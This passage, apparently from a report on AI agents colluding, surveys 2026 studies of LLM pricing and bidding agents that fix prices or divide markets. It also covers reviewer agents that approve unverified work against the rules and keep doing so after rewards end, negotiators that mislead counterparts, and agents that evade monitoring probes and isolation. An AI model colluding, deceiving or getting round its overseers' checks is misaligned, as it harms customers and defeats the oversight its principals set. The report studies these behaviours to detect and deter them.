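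*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking one firm at a time can miss coordination altogether. Suppose two bidders compete for an item, and each bid is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages about $67. If they always bid the same amount, it averages $50. The seller loses about $17 on average, yet each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. The paper argues that even the regret audits Hartline and colleagues propose may fail to reveal this.

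An authority could compare firms with each other instead, but honest firms' bids also move together when they respond to the same news. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of bids by 39 bidders in auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. To keep false alarms to 5%, a screen for correlation between two bidders' unexplained bids needed a threshold of at least 0.50. In a separate experiment, language-model agents that shared a model had a correlation of only about 0.05. The screen would miss them, although such a weak correlation should also cost the seller little.

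Monitoring works best when it covers both messages and outcomes such as prices. A monitor can use messages to prove that two agents made contact, but it needs price data to tell whether customers paid more. Prices alone can suggest harm without showing its cause. In the double auction, for example, the overseer read every message, but only the trades showed that prices stayed high once the chief executive put pressure on the sellers.

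Screening can also make message monitors more reliable by helping an authority choose where to use them. Suppose screening picks out markets in which 200 of every 1,000 conversations are collusive, instead of 20. The monitor from the earlier illustration would then flag 180 collusive conversations and 40 innocent ones, so about 82% of its flags would be correct.

### What logs add as legal evidence

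An authority that suspects collusion needs evidence against particular firms before it can take intrusive steps such as a surprise search. Imhof and colleagues write that tests of a whole market rarely provide such evidence, whereas flags on individual contracts can identify the bidders and places to investigate. Investigators can then use logs to establish which agents were in contact, when, what one offered and how the other replied, information that is missing from the bids or prices.

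If a log shows that one lamp seller's agent sent its planned price to the other's, a European authority has proof of contact and can presume, under *Anic*, that both firms acted on what they learned. In the United States, the same log could provide the evidence of communication that successful cases have almost always included, although *Twombly* may make it hard for a customer who sues to obtain the log.

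Logs can also protect an honest firm. If an agent raised its price at 9:00 and received a rival's proposal at 9:05, the proposal did not cause the increase, although it might explain why the price stayed high. A record of the owner's instructions, the agent's refusals and any alerts to staff would help a court decide what the firm knew and whether it took precautions.

An agent's logged reasoning is weaker evidence of collusion than a logged message. If an agent writes "we agreed to hold $20" in its reasoning, that supports other proof of an agreement, but "my rival will probably hold $20" is consistent with lawfully predicting a rival's price.

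A log could also let an investigator replay an agent's decision with and without a message, and so supply the proof of causation that Rose and colleagues had to leave out of their working definition. The investigator would need a record of the messages, instructions and market data the agent had read, and access to the same version of the model with the same settings. The market data are especially important because *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion between algorithms that update at different times depends strongly on the information they use to set prices.

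A log of the agents' communication covers only the channels that someone thought to record, and the agents must not be able to edit it. People inside a firm may know about unrecorded channels. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

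An authority can detect more if it sees how an agent sets prices than if it sees only past prices, but firms want to keep their data and methods confidential. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* treats this as a trade-off for regulation to settle. Competitors should not have the same access as the authority. If both lamp shops could read a common log of their agents' plans and costs, they would be exchanging competitively sensitive information through the log.

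## What restrictions achieve and what they cost

Besides keeping logs, a company that finds its agents colluding can write a rule into their instructions, take away what they gain from colluding, replace one of them, erase their memories or cut off their messages. Researchers tested most of these measures in 2026. The results depend heavily on whether anything enforces the restriction and whether collusion has already begun.

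### A written rule and an enforced one

The easiest restriction to impose is a paragraph in the agent's instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared this with an enforced rule. They used the same market as Lin's team, where two firms can profit by taking one product each. The agents could not message each other, so the experiment tests rules against collusion rather than a ban on communication.

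The researchers ran 90 games in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had no rule. In the second, they read a notice that prohibited firms from coordinating cuts in output or dividing products between them, and warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions. In the third, a simple program tracked each firm's output and market share. When the firms appeared to be dividing the market, it issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and in a few cases a suspension. Every agent could see its own and its rival's standing, and what it had to do to recover.

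| Outcome | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Games with strong or severe division | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Firms' average combined profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written rule reduced the number of severe cases from 45 to 40, a difference that chance could easily produce. Under the rule, market division became milder when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but worse when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. In Keppo's pricing market, an instruction not to collude brought GPT-5 Mini's prices almost down to cost, so an owner cannot assume that an instruction that works in one market will work in another.

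The enforced rule changed what the firms could earn. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterrence as

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In Lin's version of the market, a firm earns 1,800 a round by dividing the products, and Δπ is about 356. A 35% fine takes 630 of the 1,800, which is enough if it follows at least 56% of the time. A 100% fine is enough if it follows 20% of the time.

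But the threat of penalties alone rarely made firms comply. The program had to act in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines in total, so a rule of this kind needs continuing enforcement as well as a published list of penalties.

The measured improvement also somewhat overstates the program's benefit. The researchers scored collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the program punished firms for much the same things. Its notices also advised agents to diversify. Two firms could satisfy the program by each making some of both products while still holding total output down. Buyers would then gain nothing, and might even lose, because each firm would make more of the product that costs it more to make. The fall in profit suggests that competition did increase, but the fines may account for part of that fall.

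### Warnings, damages and a new seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three measures in the pricing market that Fish's team used. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, with either the profit wording or the volume wording from the original experiment. The first measure was a warning in the instructions that a regulator was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from the profits the agents saw. The third added a seller that set a random price each period around the two-seller competitive price of $1.47.

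| Measure | Average price, profit wording | Runs above the competitive price | Average price, volume wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 |

(The run counts are for the profit wording.)

The warning removed more than half of the overcharge but left most runs above the competitive price. The damages worked better. In each period, the regulator calculated a probability of detection, φ, which rose with the average price. It also kept a running total, X, of each seller's past overcharges. The agent then saw its profit minus φ × X. If a lamp shop had run up $2,000 in overcharges and faced a 10% chance of detection, its agent would see a daily profit of $300 instead of $500. A price cut would immediately shrink the deduction by reducing φ.

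Nobody told the agents about this formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have learned that high prices earned them less, which suggests the formula might work on agents that respond to results but ignore warnings. But the regulator knew the exact competitive price because Garra had set the demand and cost functions. In a real market, an authority would have to estimate it, which is the difficulty Turner raised about courts that set prices. The formula also penalises high prices whatever their cause, so an innocent seller with an unusually attractive product could have to pay damages.

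Adding a seller had the largest effect, partly because the random seller would lower the competitive price for the other two from $1.47 to about $1.38 even without collusion. The agents priced below that, so the new seller also seems to have disrupted their coordination. Entry can disrupt coordination among people too. Idowu and colleagues describe how France's three mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, after which all three launched cheap brands. Entry costs far more than a warning, though, because somebody has to supply the product and risk losing money on it.

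These figures are rough because they come from one model and only seven runs for each wording and measure. Still, in both experiments, agents responded more reliably when colluding became less profitable than when they only read that it was forbidden.

### Ending collusion after it has formed

Those measures were in place while the agents were still settling on a strategy. A company that discovers collusion late faces a harder problem, because its agents already remember colluding. Cahyono (2026) studied this problem in *Sticky Collusion*, using a setting designed by Shi and colleagues in which pairs of agents checked each other's work.

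Each agent examines a piece of code, records whether it has a bug, and reports to its partner. The partner then accepts or rejects the work, but the rules allow it to accept only after reading the complete log of what the first agent did. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and the agents have only two rounds of 200-character messages, so neither can accept without breaking the rule. A verdict earns 10 points if it correctly reflects whether the partner did the task properly, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

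Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards, across 15 histories per model.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
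| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past messages deleted, reward stops | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never had a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. But removing the reward did little to stop it. The unexplained penalty also had no clear effect, although it was as large as the reward. Garra's pricing agents did respond to an unexplained penalty. One likely reason is that their penalty applied while they were still learning which prices were most profitable, whereas Cahyono's agents had already concluded that a summary was good enough. Pricing agents can also lower a price gradually and see their profit recover.

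Replacing one agent stops collusion once the reward has ended, but only because collusion takes two agents. The new agent always rejected unverified work, while the one that stayed still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the new agent often learned to accept it too. Within five episodes, collusion had re-formed in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one colluder, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent was a different company's model.

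Cahyono cites earlier research in which collusion between Q-learning agents broke down when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its strategy to the partner it trained with. The language-model agents had instead learned something they could apply to any partner.

Erasing both memories stopped the collusion every time and is easy to do with software, but the agents also lose everything useful they have learned. Erasing only part of the memory was unreliable. Deleting past messages completely stopped collusion between GPT-6-Luna pairs but had no effect on DeepSeek, which could apparently reconstruct the habit from the rest of its record. If a company closes a channel after collusion has started, the collusion may therefore well continue, as it did among Fonseca and Normann's students.

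The remedy with the smallest downside was removing the message limit. Cahyono told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluders read the logs and accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, almost exactly as rarely as agents with no memory of colluding.

In this setting, a restriction on communication had helped cause the collusion. A company might impose a short message limit to stop a coding agent from persuading its reviewer to approve its work, just as the overseer in the double auction limited sellers to five characters. If the limit also leaves no room for the evidence the reviewer needs, the reviewer can only block all work or approve it on trust, and a reward for finished work encourages it to approve.

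The harm from this collusion is debatable. The partner's work was often correct, and accepting a summary is a sensible response to an impossible rule, but the company lost the independent check it had asked for. Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so the figures may overstate how persistent collusion is in general. Pilot tests in two markets did not settle whether price fixing is equally persistent. New agents there had no clear tendency to compete, so Cahyono could not tell a lasting agreement from ordinary behaviour.

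### Leniency and other measures borrowed from human cartels

Authorities often break up human cartels by giving members a reason to confess. The first firm to report a cartel can escape punishment, so each member has to worry that another will report first. Idowu and colleagues give the example of MAN, a truck maker that revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other members a total of €2.93 billion.

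A platform could waive the penalty for the first agent that reports a collusive arrangement and hands over its logs, and give smaller rewards for later reports. It could also run separate whistleblower agents that earn a bounty for each verified case and have no share in the profits of collusion.

When agents collude without messages, there might be nothing to report. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that rewards a price cut instead. Suppose both lamp shops charge $20. The platform promises to cover the lost revenue of whichever shop cuts its price first, but only if the other shop retaliates. The first shop can then charge $19.99, take all the customers that day and ignore the threat of a price war. Both shops know this, so each wants to cut first. In theory, the price falls to the competitive level at once and the platform never pays anything.

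Agents might exploit a scheme that rewards them for reporting collusion, by taking turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards or by filing false reports against competitors. An authority can check a manager's emails and testimony, but an agent's account of its own behaviour may be hard to verify. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may also have no record of an agreement, and nothing in it that corresponds to knowing it has colluded.

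Leniency also conflicts with strict limits on communication. Idowu and colleagues note that an agent may be unable to report collusion if its messages are too restricted. The solution is to always let an agent write to a person or program that oversees it, even when it cannot write to its rivals.

Punishing agents is harder than punishing firms. The World Bank barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from its contracts for two years for collusive and fraudulent practices. A platform could bar an agent in the same way, but the owner could relaunch it under a new name, or alter it slightly and call it a different agent. Sanctions on the owner are more likely to last. Cahyono's results show that resetting an agent can also end collusion, so an authority should check whether the new copy has kept the old one's memory.

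Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating agents, as some regulators rotate staff to keep them from growing too close to the firms they oversee. Rotating one agent at a time could fail, since an experienced colluder can draw in each newcomer as long as colluding is still rewarded. Replacing both agents and changing the reward would be safer.

A measure used against collusion between human bidders would be simple to adapt to AI agents. In public procurement, a bidder may have to sign a certificate stating that it has not consulted its competitors. A false certificate makes prosecution easier, although signing one doesn't prevent contact. The owner of a pricing agent could similarly certify that the agent has no channel to rivals. The owner would then have to check, and the firm would find it harder to claim later that nobody there had thought about the risk.

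### What communication contributes

The harm done by closing a channel depends mostly on who uses it. The pricing agents of two lamp shops have almost nothing to tell each other that would help a customer. But a buyer and a seller need to communicate to reach a deal, as do agents on the same team to divide up work and share what they learn.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) removed the messages that a buyer and a seller could otherwise send with their prices. In each round, both agents named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Otherwise they tried again, for up to six rounds. There was always a price that would benefit both.

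The largest effect was on a small model, Qwen3-8B, that the researchers had trained to earn as much as possible as a seller. When one version of this seller did not know the most the buyer would pay, it closed 63% of its deals with messages and 2.5% (two of 80) without them. When it knew the buyer's limit but the buyer did not know the seller's, removing messages lowered its rate from 76% to 30%. The seller apparently needed messages to get buyers to accept its aggressive offers.

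Losing those deals did not hurt buyers on average, however. Suppose a seller can get $1 elsewhere for a bag of rice and the buyer can get one elsewhere for $2. On that scale, the trained seller's price averaged slightly more than $2 in deals made with messages, so the average buyer would have done better to buy elsewhere. Removing the messages therefore protected the buyer, though the seller lost its profit.

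A trained buyer also relied on messages to get a lower price. When it knew the seller's lowest price and the seller did not know the buyer's limit, it paid the equivalent of about $1.28 with messages and $1.49 without. A model that judged the conversations found this buyer less honest after training, so the buyer probably got some of its discount by misleading the seller. With GPT-5.2, which the researchers had not trained, removing messages clearly changed the price in only one of four conditions.

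These agents had to agree only on a price, which they could usually do by exchanging numbers alone. A shop that orders lamps from a manufacturer also has to discuss voltage, packaging, faults and delivery dates, so messages are likely to be much more useful in ordinary trade. In a negotiation, it makes more sense to target deception, which a platform can address by verifying claims or punishing false ones, than to ban messages and lose the useful ones too.

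Evidence about groups with a shared interest comes mainly from GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced in 2024. In it, several agents draw on one resource, such as the fish in a lake. In a version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds at most 100 units of fish, and after each round's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 units every round indefinitely, but if each takes 12, they empty the lake in the third round.

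*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports that agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22%. Most models failed even when they could communicate, and the best survival rate was below 54%. Those models are now old, and current ones may work out the sustainable catch without discussing it.

Later evidence is less clear. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models used up a shared supply of apples so consistently that the researchers ran the longest version with people only. They left similar numbers of apples and trees whether or not they could communicate, but communication made more difference to how well they coped with disruptions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) points out that communication might promote manipulation instead of cooperation when agents compete for several resources and can come into conflict.

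Agents can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In GovSim, a shared resource lasted four more simulated months (one month per round) when the agents' instructions included a line describing what would happen to it if everyone took more than a certain amount. A company could likewise give each agent a quota, which would have helped the Anthropic agents that flooded a job queue because they couldn't coordinate. Quotas work when the company knows the right limits in advance, but agents that have to respond to surprises still need to communicate.

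The fishing game also shows why no filter can separate good messages from bad by wording alone. "Let's each take less this month" is a way to conserve fish when said among fishers who share a lake, but between two firms that sell fish it is a proposal to restrict output and raise the price. The difference is whether the agreement harms people the agents should be serving.

### Weighing a channel

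A simple model can organise these considerations. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let B be the benefit of a channel and d the extra harm it is expected to cause. Monitoring prevents a share m of that harm and costs c, while enforcing a ban costs e. The net value of each policy is:

- open: B − d
- monitored: B − (1 − m)d − c
- banned: −e

Suppose d = 20, m = 0.5, c = 1 and e = 2.

| Benefit of the channel | Open | Monitored | Banned |
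|---|---|---|---|
| B = 5 | −15 | −6 | −2 |
| B = 15 | −5 | 4 | −2 |

The ban is best when the channel is worth 5, and monitoring is best when it is worth 15. The ban and monitoring are equally good when B = (1 − m)d + c − e, which is 9 here. Monitoring beats an open channel whenever md is greater than c, regardless of the benefit. An open channel therefore makes sense mainly when the possible harm is so small that preventing half of it would not justify the monitor.

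Only the extra harm that messages cause counts toward d. If two lamp agents would reach $20 just by watching each other's prices, messages add no harm for customers and d is zero. If they would charge $11 without messages, and messages would raise the price to $20 half the time, d is half of $900, or $450 a day.

The value of m can also change once agents adapt. In the committee experiments, evasion cut one probe's catch rate from 87% to 55%. If catching an attempt always prevented the harm, this change would raise the benefit needed to justify monitoring from 1.6 to 8. The cost c should include the time people spend on false alarms and the honest work those alarms interrupt.

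The model's simplest version also assumes that a ban works. In 2026, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, agents got round restrictions meant to isolate them and communicated, so a ban needs enforcement. If a fifth of the harm gets through, the ban is worth −0.2 × 20 − 2 = −6, which is no better than monitoring when B is 5. When agents evade a ban by moving to a hidden channel, the monitor also can't see their messages, a further disadvantage that the model leaves out.

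A company can restrict some messages in a channel and allow others. Suppose two shops' agents discuss both deliveries and future prices. The delivery messages are worth 14 and cause 2 in expected harm, while the price messages are worth 1 and cause 18. Together they have a benefit of 15 and a harm of 20, so monitoring the whole channel yields 4, as before. Leaving the delivery messages open yields 12, and enforcing a ban on the price messages subtracts 2, for a total of 10. Splitting the channel this way is better than monitoring all of it as long as enforcement and any harm from price talk hidden in delivery messages together reduce the 12 by less than 8.

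The same approach fits the pair of agents that check each other's work. Complete logs and test results make the checking useful, while most of the risk comes from bargaining over the verdict. A company could let logs of any length through automatically and keep the reviewer from discussing its decision until that decision is recorded. This would restrict the agents more than an open chat would, but it would give the reviewer far more evidence than two 200-character messages.
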